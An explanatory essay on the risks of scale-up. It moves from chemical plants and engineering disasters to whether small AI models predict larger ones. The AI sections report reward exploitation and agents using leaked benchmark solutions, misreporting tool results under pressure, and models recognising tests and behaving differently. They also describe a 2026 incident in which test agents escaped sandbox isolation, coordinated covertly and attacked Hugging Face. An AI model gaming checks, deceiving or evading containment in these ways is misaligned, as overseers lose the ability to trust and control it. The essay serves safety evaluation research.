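Plant size had no detectable relationship with production, but this does not mean that scale-up was harmless, because the study counted large scale-ups of existing units as unproven technology. It also reported very occasional process failures in plants that were standard in every way except for a modest scale-up.

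The study found no relationship between a company's use of pilot plants and its costs or production. Missing data weakened this comparison, and companies that build pilots may do so for their hardest projects, which would hide any benefit. Still, Merrow and colleagues concluded that success at a smaller scale did not remove the risks of a first commercial plant, and that a demonstration plant should use commercial-size equipment. They also advised companies to get the first plant running before designing the next, so that they could learn from it.

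### Evidence since 1981

Merrow's 2024 paper draws on nearly 1,300 projects with some new technology. Each new step added an average of 3.1 percent to the cost overrun, measured against the budget at final approval, but companies raised their reserves for unexpected costs by only 0.3 percent per step. In plants that handled liquids and gases, each new step lowered production by 2.6 percent, much less than in the 1981 formula. In plants that handled uniform solids, the loss was nearly 8 percent per step. In the second half of their first year, plants that processed mixed solids, such as ore or municipal waste, and had three new steps produced less than half of what their owners had planned.

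In about half of the projects, the only new element was the combination of proven steps. Each new connection added an average of 2.7 percent to the overrun and cut production by 4.7 percent of capacity late in the first year. The 1981 study found no effect on production after allowing for other factors, but it covered far fewer plants. The later result suggests that the shared pipework in a plant of parallel units deserves as much attention as the units themselves. Merrow led both studies, and IPA sells advice on avoiding these problems, so the newer figures are not an independent check.

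Projects that use proven technology can also run into trouble. IPA's *Low-Carbon Projects* reports that 12 early low-carbon projects did worse on cost and schedule than 436 other projects from the same period, even though they relied on proven technology and most were not very large. In Merrow's data, technology that was new only to the company using it added 8 percent to cost growth.

### Official guidance and small firms

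The HSE's leaflet for small and medium-sized chemical companies advises them to consider the effect of scale both when they move a process from the laboratory to the plant and when they increase the quantities in an existing one, as T2 did at batch 42. Firms should first try to remove the hazard, for example by feeding an ingredient slowly or by using a heating medium that cannot become hot enough to decompose the mixture. Alarms and automatic controls come next, followed by measures such as relief vents that limit the damage from a runaway. A firm that cannot justify buying its own calorimeters can pay a test house or a consultant instead. HSE's *Designing and operating safe chemical reaction processes* (2000) gives fuller guidance on batch processes.

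Nobody appears to have published a count of how often small firms skip these stages. Etchells, an HSE specialist inspector, wrote that companies reported a number of batch-reactor runaways in Britain every year, but incident reports leave out firms that skipped the tests and had no incident. The RAND study can't supply a count either, because most of the companies that were unable to take part were smaller firms without the staff to assemble the data. Firms that short of staff might also struggle to test their processes. Even among the companies that did take part, some were likely to build a pilot for any pioneer plant, while others were comfortable going straight from the bench to commercial scale and built a pilot only as a last resort.

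## What the engineering cases share and where they differ

The table compares eleven failures. Its last column shows how long anyone had known about the earliest precursors, even if the people in charge had not.

| Case | What the record covered | What left its range | Precursors | How long anyone had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | The heavier Forth Bridge | Load on long struts | Struts bending during construction | Weeks |
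| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 | Heavier, wider suspension bridges under traffic | Weight, width and stiffness against twisting | A pier that twisted in the wind, and a wind-tunnel model | 104 years for the pier, months for the model |
| Comet, 1954 | Almost 25,000 flying hours and one test section | Pressure cycles on cabins that had not been overloaded | A crack in the test section | Four months |
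| Ferrybridge, 1965 | Similar towers at eleven power stations | Gusts on a group of towers | None reported | – |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Earlier machines with hardware interlocks | Protection by hardware | Blown fuses on the Therac-20 | Since that machine arrived, as a nuisance |
| Challenger, 1986 | 24 flights | Joint temperature | O-ring damage on seven flights | Four years |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Flights of Ariane 4 | Horizontal velocity | None | – |
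| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Walking on surfaces that do not move | Crowd size on a deck that can sway | Other bridges that swayed under crowds | 28 years, though not to the designers |
| Columbia, 2003 | 112 flights | Size of the foam and where it struck | Foam lost from the same ramp on six flights | Nearly 20 years |
| T2 Laboratories, 2007 | About 110 laboratory and 174 plant batches | Temperature after the cooling failed | A runaway in batch 5 | More than two years |
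| Gulfstream G650, 2011 | Earlier test take-offs | The wing's angle to the air near the ground | Two rolls that no pilot had commanded | Four and a half months |

Most of these disaster-free records still contained anomalies, and nine of the eleven cases had at least one precursor. Ariane 5 is the clear exception. The value that later overflowed had stayed far below its limit on Ariane 4, so no flight log could have contained a warning. Ferrybridge may be another exception, but ministers said only that no comparable accident had happened before, so there may have been smaller damage that nobody reported.

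Some precursors were easier to see than others. NASA's and T2's occurred in their own flights and batches. The precursors of the Tacoma and Millennium bridge failures had mostly occurred on other people's bridges, so the designers could honestly believe their own record was clean. Some anomalies were also misleading. For example, the months of bouncing at Tacoma had a different mechanism from the twist.

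### Four errors

At Tacoma and on the Millennium Bridge, the theory left out an effect. Deflection theory had no term for wind adding energy to the deck's twisting, and the Millennium Bridge designers' figures for walking did not account for a moving deck. Checking each input against its tested range does not catch this error, because the missing variable is not one of the inputs. An experiment can catch it if its setup produces the effect even when no one has thought of it, as a wind tunnel test of a model does.

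De Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin that earlier overloads had strengthened against fatigue, so the specimen was unlike the product. T2's glass vessel was also unrepresentative, because it lost heat easily. Running such a test for longer does not correct the error and may add to it, since de Havilland drew its confidence from the 16,000 cycles it applied after the overloads.

NASA used models outside the range of their data when it applied Crater to the foam and the erosion formula to a ring that had never sealed. This error is often easy to catch. For Crater, the engineers only had to compare the 1,200 cubic inches of foam with the 3 cubic inches used in the largest test. Ariane 5's engineers could have made the same kind of comparison if the requirements had included the new trajectory.

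On both shuttles, managers reclassified warnings as normal, a pattern Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. A longer record makes this error worse. Gulfstream's team came close to the same error, but it had seen only two rolls, too few to seem routine, and it explained each one away.

### How the cases differ

Some of the systems failed on crossing a threshold, and others failed from accumulated damage. A crowd of 150 could cross the Millennium Bridge every day without making it more likely to sway, whereas each flight added fatigue damage to a Comet's cabin. Operators can stay below a threshold indefinitely if they know where it is. To guard against accumulated damage, they need a test specimen that has always had much more use than any unit in the fleet.

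Very little of the physics was new. Engineers knew about metal fatigue long before the Comet, and aircraft designers were testing for flutter five years before the Tacoma bridge fell. The shuttle's foam loss was closer to an unknown, because NASA never established why the foam came off. So was the sideways push of a crowd, which Arup measured only after the Millennium Bridge had swayed. But where the physics was known, it was often known in another profession or country. An outside reviewer or a literature search could have helped in those cases, whereas understanding the foam loss required experiments.

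The cases also differ in how many people made the error. Moisseiff at Tacoma and Cooper at Quebec each made judgments that others accepted because of their standing. A second engineer repeating the calculations could have found the missing weight at Quebec, but would have reproduced Moisseiff's result at Tacoma, because the reviewers used the same theory. At NASA, dozens of people handled the O-ring evidence and no single judgment stands out. The officials who approved the last launch did not know of the engineers' objections. Another reviewer would have helped little there unless that person could stop the launch.

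### Experiments on near misses

Psychologists have reproduced part of this behaviour. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

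The effect also appeared with hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked participants whether they would buy flood insurance for a newly bought house. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 participants were divided into three groups. One group was told nothing about the past, one was told of a near miss the year before, and one was told of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that people told of near misses bought less insurance, and that this held for risk experts as well as the public. In a second experiment, people told of near misses were also less willing to evacuate.

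*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes near misses that people see as disasters avoided, which make a system look resilient, from those they see as disasters that almost happened, which make it look vulnerable. Only the first kind encourages risk-taking. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for industrial hygienists, reads the research as showing that people who hear of the second kind take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing.

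Other researchers have confirmed some of this. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey in which 142 pilots read about flights into doubtful weather. Every version began the same way but ended in a safe flight, a close call or a crash. The pilots judged the close calls much like the safe flights. Most of them flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

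A paid experiment found instead that near misses made some buyers of insurance slightly more cautious. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people trade insurance against losses on a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost 18 units of money. A near miss was a stop next to that field. Buyers who bid against one another in a market offered about 0.26 units more after a near miss, on an average bid of about 2.2. Near misses had no significant effect on people who only stated what the insurance was worth to them.

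The wheel's odds were printed in front of the players, so they could learn nothing from a near miss. An engineer looking at an eroded O-ring does not know the odds. Dillon and Tinsley's scenarios are closer to that position, although their participants had nothing at stake. Evidence from real behaviour is mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, which found that evacuating unnecessarily for the first had little influence on whether South Carolina's residents left for the second. An analysis of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and summarised by Newswise, found that airlines improved after accidents but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, as with ice on the wings. They tended to overlook kinds of event that had not yet caused an accident. This is the most relevant result for scale-up,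 where the dangerous mechanism is often one that has done no harm so far.

Feeling reassured by a near miss is not always a mistake. Sandman points out that someone who knows how often near misses turn into accidents should treat more near misses as more danger. Someone who does not know can reasonably count each harmless one as evidence that they seldom do. Both points can hold for the same record. Suppose Thiokol's engineers had at first thought that hot gas would damage a field joint on one flight in 1,000, and that such damage had an even chance of destroying the shuttle. The risk would then be 1 in 2,000 per flight. By January 1986 they had seen damage on 7 of 23 inspected flights and no disaster. If they had begun by treating every possible chance of disaster as equally likely, seven harmless cases would lower their estimate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 9. The risk per flight would be

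7/23 × 1/9 ≈ 1/30

This is nearly 70 times the original figure. The harmless outcomes were evidence in the joint's favour, but the discovery that gas was reaching the rings so often was much stronger evidence against it.

### Cases chosen because they failed

The main objection to learning from these cases is that people wrote about them because they failed. Sandman asks whether a tank that blew up had more near misses beforehand than tanks that did not. If not, its near misses were not a useful warning.

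How well a precursor predicts disaster depends on how often successful scale-ups had one too. Suppose engineers carry out 1,000 scale-ups, 10 end in disaster, and 8 of those 10 had precursors. If a tenth of the 990 successes also had precursors, a scale-up with a precursor has 8 chances in 107 of ending in disaster, or about 7.5 percent, against 1 percent overall. If four-fifths of the successes had them, the figure is 8 in 800, or 1 percent, and a precursor doesn't help predict disaster. The table shows precursors in nine of eleven cases, which is consistent with either situation.

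The objection is weaker against the evidence for how the failures happened. Investigators burst a Comet cabin in a tank, broke a wing panel with foam, set off a runaway reaction in T2's mixture in small test cells and made the Ariane software fail in a simulated flight. Those results do not depend on how anyone selected the accidents. The objection also does not defeat the temperature evidence for the O-rings, which compares damaged flights with undamaged ones. The selection does undermine claims about how often scale-up fails, or how often such warnings come before a failure.

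Hindsight makes the problem worse. Walmsley and Gilbey asked another 62 pilots how likely three planned flights were to end safely, in a close call or in a crash. Ten days later they told the pilots what had happened and asked them to recall their predictions. For the safe flights and the crashes, the pilots remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Witnesses at an inquiry also recall their expectations after learning the outcome. Farquharson told reporters that his team had foreseen the end of the Tacoma bridge, but he said so after it fell, so his account is weaker evidence than the telegram that Cooper sent before the Quebec Bridge fell or Boisjoly's letter of July 1985. There were no such written warnings about the foam, so its danger is easier to see now than it was before Columbia's last launch.

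### The Saturn V

A fair comparison should include successful scale-ups, and one of the boldest was the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. Until 1963 NASA planned to test its large rockets in steps, first with a live lower stage under dummy upper stages and then with one more live stage at a time. Wernher von Braun, who directed the Marshall centre, recalls in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that experienced engineers avoided more than one major change between flights. They expected at least ten uncrewed Saturn V flights.

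George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed programme, replaced this plan with "all-up" testing, in which every stage would be live on the first flight. According to American Spacecraft's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, he wanted only two or three flights without a crew. He based the decision partly on the success of the first four flights of a much smaller predecessor, the Saturn I, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

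Von Braun thought the idea "sounded reckless" but found Mueller's argument impeccable. Liquid hydrogen is so light that the upper stages needed enormous tanks. Water ballast of the same weight would fit in much smaller tanks, so a rocket with dummy stages would be far shorter than the real one. The aerodynamic forces on it would differ, and it would bend and vibrate differently. The step-by-step plan would therefore have tested a specimen unlike the product, as de Havilland did.

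NASA did not skip steps on the ground. Engineers fired the complete first stage in a test stand at its full thrust of 7.5 million pounds. They tested parts under slightly harsher conditions than they expected in flight, and simulated whole flights with high winds or a failed engine. The first launch, on 9 November 1967, succeeded. It was planned to take 4,098 measurements, so that one flight could show engineers where the margins were small.

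On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced one of the shutdowns and the failed restart to small fuel lines that had vibrated until they broke. In ground tests, air had liquefied around the cold lines and damped the vibration, which could not happen in space. NASA changed the lines instead of waiving the problem, and put a crew on the next flight, which orbited the Moon.

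The Saturn V flew 13 times without destroying itself or losing a crew. By the formula used for the foam strikes, that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as 1 in 5, although the designers' goal was 1 in 100. People also remember the Saturn V because it succeeded. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket also flew with live upper stages from the start, but its engineers had never fired the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed during the first stage's burn. Two rockets are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast suggests that the ground tests mattered more than the number of live stages on the first flight.

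### What a base rate would need

To find out how often scale-up ends in disaster, researchers would have to list scale-ups before knowing how they turned out. They would need a rule for what counts as a scale-up, such as an increase of more than 10% in span, volume or load over the largest earlier version. They would have to follow each one for a fixed period, because the Comet failed after 900 to 1,300 flights and the Tacoma bridge after four months. They would also need records of anomalies made at the time. If the true rate were near 1 in 100, a list of 300 scale-ups would include only about three disasters, so a useful list would need thousands of cases.

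The record of anomalies is the hardest part to get because it depends on people reporting them. According to Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*, Madsen found that NASA staff logged more near misses when their leaders stressed safety, and the reported rate was at one of its lowest levels when Columbia took off. Few reported anomalies may therefore mean that a project is safe or that its staff have stopped reporting them.

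None of the best-known studies estimates how often scale-ups fail. Sibly and Walker, Blockley, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board all started from accidents. The RAND study came closer, since it drew its 44 plants from companies' projects whether or not they had gone well, but it measured cost and production, not disasters. Rockets would be a better place to begin, because launches are few, public and carefully counted. The range safety officer's count of rocket failures, which Feynman used, is the right kind of data, though it mixes new designs with mature ones. Splitting such a count by how far each rocket went beyond its predecessor would give a failure rate for steps of different sizes.

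## Whether small AI models have predicted larger ones

AI developers can compare designs of different sizes more easily than rocket engineers can, because they often train the same kind of model at several sizes and can give each one the same test. Most of these models are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions.

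An AI model can be scaled up in several ways. Developers can train it with more computation or give it more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They can give it longer tasks, connect it to tools such as a web browser, which turns it into an agent that acts as well as answers, or make it available to more people. Longer tasks, new tools and more users can all come without any change to the model, much as Ariane 4's guidance software was used on a new trajectory with its code unchanged.

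### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, training data and training computation grow. The error follows a power law,

error ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by the same factor. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But the law describes an average over all kinds of text, and a single ability or fault can follow a different path.

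In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities are absent in small models but present in large ones, and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the metrics researchers chose. For example, steady improvement can look like a jump if a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent.

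*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected that a smooth metric can improve when the ability has not. One such metric is the Brier score, a common measure of how accurate probabilities are. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100 percent gets a worse Brier score than one that gives each option 25 percent, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper found that some abilities still appeared past a threshold when measured with continuous metrics.

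Both sides can be partly right about safety. Harm is often all-or-nothing, like success on the ten-step task, so it can appear suddenly even if the skill behind it grew steadily. A tester who measures the steps separately would get some warning, as flight testers do when they track a wing's frequencies as well as its damping.

### A flawed reward that small models did not exploit

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Reward exploitation means earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings and trained programs whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

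In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the models for average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Models above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because more cars were on the motorway than waiting to join it, but the waiting passengers never reached their destinations.

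As models became more capable, performance on the true aim fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of those five. The reward was flawed from the beginning, but the smaller models had not found the behaviour that exploited it. Greater capability was sometimes harmless or useful. In a video game with a flawed reward for surviving without shooting, larger models steered better and improved their true score. These were small programs in simple simulations, so the experiments show that an abrupt change can happen, but not how often it happens in language models.

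### Reward exploitation in newer models

The largest comparison across recent generations comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and tests. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed tasks on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Language models judged whether each pass was genuine, counting a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got around the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to its score.

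The results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, were as follows.

| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was looking up the official solution, which the test had left accessible to the agent. GPT-5.1 had almost no violations, which did not predict the later rate of 68 percent. Of the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, 70 had violations only by GPT-5.6 Sol and one only by GPT-5.1.

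Extending the rising trend would also have given a wrong prediction, because the next models' rates fell sharply. Part of the fall is an artefact, since a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better training, because the test settings, including what the agents could access, were not the same for every model. Rates were much lower on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the rate for OpenAI's successive models rose from 1 to 13 percent and then fell to zero, while Anthropic's rose from 1.5 percent for Fable 5 to 3 percent for Fable 5.1.

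Other tests show exploitation falling with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between how well an agent's software does on tests the agent can see and how well it does on hidden ones. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones because they had fitted their code to the checks they could see. Stronger models came closer to building what the task required, and their gap was smaller, though it never reached zero.

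The two studies probably measure different behaviors. A weak model may fit its code to the visible tests because it can't do the real work, and this stops as models become more capable. Finding and using a leaked solution takes skill, so it can become more common as models improve, until developers train against it or block access to the solution.

As models improve, their exploitation of tests may also shift to harder tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that exploitation became rarer among Anthropic's reasoning models as they solved more problems, but found no significant trend over time across all models. It could not rule out that models still exploit tests at the same rate on problems too hard for them to solve. If so, exploitation would fall steadily on a fixed set of problems, but users who moved on to harder work could still encounter it.

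Larger models are not reliably better at grading answers either. Developers often train a language model against the scores of a second one, called a reward model. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models of 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to get a score it didn't deserve. The models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of manipulation.

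### Deception and longer tasks

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested whether agents misreport facts they can see, for example by saying that a download succeeded after the tool reported a missing file. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, a routine neutral one and an induced one that added pressure, a reward, a chance to go unchecked or a conflict between goals without changing the facts. A language model judged the results and agreed with human raters on 97 percent of a sample of 100. The table gives the share of deceptive results for six of the nine models, in the neutral version and then the induced one.

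| Model | Reporting on tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 99.6% |

How deception rates change with capability depends on the task and the developer. From Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, to Opus 5, the rate of induced deception about tools fell by nearly half, but the rate in coding more than doubled. In coding, DeepSeek's Pro model had half the rate of the lighter Flash. Haiku 4.5 is a generation older than the other two Claude models, so the Claude comparison mixes size with age.

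Deception rates differ more between the two versions of a task than between most models. On long tasks in the neutral version, Grok 4.5 was deceptive 3 percent of the time, the second-lowest rate after one of OpenAI's models. Under inducement it was the most deceptive of the nine models. A developer with only the neutral results would have seen a good record and learned almost nothing about how the model behaves under pressure.

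Whether a model behaves deceptively can also depend on how hard the questions are. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions of increasing difficulty, with no pressure to deceive. Its measure of deceptive behaviour rose for every model, but weaker models such as GPT-4.1 mini began to show it at a difficulty of 5, and stronger ones such as o4-mini at 20. A test that stopped at 10 would have missed this behaviour in the stronger models. The later onset is a real improvement, as it is when a stiffer wing flutters only at a higher speed, but it is a poor reason to expect safety at every difficulty.

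Longer tasks also make failures less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats, as when the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In tests of three of the leading models of 2025 and of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones.

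Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but this is a long extrapolation from Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The more immediate problem for testers is that inconsistent errors may take many more repetitions of the same task to find than errors that recur every time. One clean pass is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

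### Test recognition

A model may also behave differently because its situation looks like a test. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, who was concerned that evaluators must work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere.

To measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers can read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They score a probe by the chance that it rates a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random prompt from real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

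*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models of 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that recognition of evaluations rises with size along a power law. It proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But it left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose results did not follow the trend, on the grounds that the models had probably seen test material in training. Three of the four model families it included had only one or two sizes, so most of the trend came from comparing different families.

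In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on more model sizes within each family. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and then partly recovered. Among three Gemma 2 models from Google, it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek also checked the Qwen models for memorisation of the test and found no sign of it. The power law therefore does not hold in general, though a probe shows only that the information is present, and a larger model may store it in a form that a simple probe detects poorly.

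As training continues, a model can also become more likely to recognize tests, even if its size doesn't change. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the o3 model through part of the training that improved its abilities. The share of safety tests in which o3's written reasoning identified the situation as a test of its conduct rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no such tests. Earlier experiments had shown that such recognition changed how often o3 misbehaved.

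Safety training then made the results harder to interpret. In one scenario, misbehaviour fell from 95 percent to under 1 percent, and reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 55 to 3 percent. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing the reasoning down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a newer model's remarks about testing in safety tests with those in real use, and similarly warns that an absence of remarks is not evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test.

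A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, because fewer of the tests count. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in similar conditions is below about 0.3 percent. But suppose it recognised 900 of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 3 percent. If its successor recognises 990, only ten are left, and the limit is about 26 percent. The test record is equally clean in all three cases. The Comet test section also differed from the aircraft in service, because earlier overloads had strengthened it, but with AI the difference can grow with each new model.

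### Forecasts that researchers checked

Forecasting from small models to larger ones has worked best for measures other than misbehaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a 2024 method that trains small models further on a chosen task and uses them to predict whether a capability will appear in models trained with modestly more computation, up to four times as much.

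Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, came closer to safety. They forecast how well a probe would detect things such as false statements or harmful requests in a model larger than those they had studied, and recorded each forecast before measuring. For detecting false statements in the Qwen 2.5 family, the probe's error, which is 1 minus the score described above, followed

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

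with N in billions of parameters. It fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Across their six tasks and five families, forecasts for the next larger model were within 0.02 of the result in 72 percent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 percent. A miss of 0.02 is still over a third of the error in the largest Qwen 2.5 model.

The constants also differ between families. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another, so one developer's small models are a poor guide to another's large ones. The law forecasts how well a monitor works, not how often the model misbehaves. Manek's probes gave an uneven line on the same Qwen 2.5 family, but they were built from only 203 pairs of prompts, while Wu and Wei's used up to a million labelled examples.

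The number of uses is another kind of scale. A model tested on a thousand prompts may go on to answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is seldom zero. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability in a sample shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

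Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could be used to forecast a model's risk over a much larger set, using four Anthropic models and requests for help with dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the true risk over 90,000 prompts in 86 percent of cases. The method assumes that the prompts people send in actual use resemble those in the test, and each forecast covers only one model.

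Forecasts of rare outputs may not be equally accurate for every model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) forecast rare outputs in eleven models from two families, fitting each forecast to 44 prompts. The largest error for each model was an underestimate, by factors ranging from 5 to 246. The error did not steadily rise or fall with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest. The small number of prompts probably explains part of the error.

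OpenAI has tested a more direct method, running the new model itself before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results. Over three releases, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Because the prompts came from real users, the new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary safety tests.

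The study also compared these forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so the previous model's rates predicted them well. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, the simulation did better in 8.

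The forecast's largest error was for a kind of reward exploitation called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real system exactly.

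## Arguments from AI's safety record

AI systems have now held billions of conversations, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Developers cite this record when they judge whether a new model is safe. But few of those conversations gave a model both the means and an incentive to do serious damage. Situations that did became more common in 2026, mostly inside AI companies, and the incidents that followed are better evidence about the safety margin than the conversations are.

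### Incidents in 2026

The most serious known incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI had confined the agents to isolated virtual computers with no internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another on an internal server, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

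OpenAI had seen precursors in late May, when an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a server outage on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. The security team closed some gaps, rebuilt the server, and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

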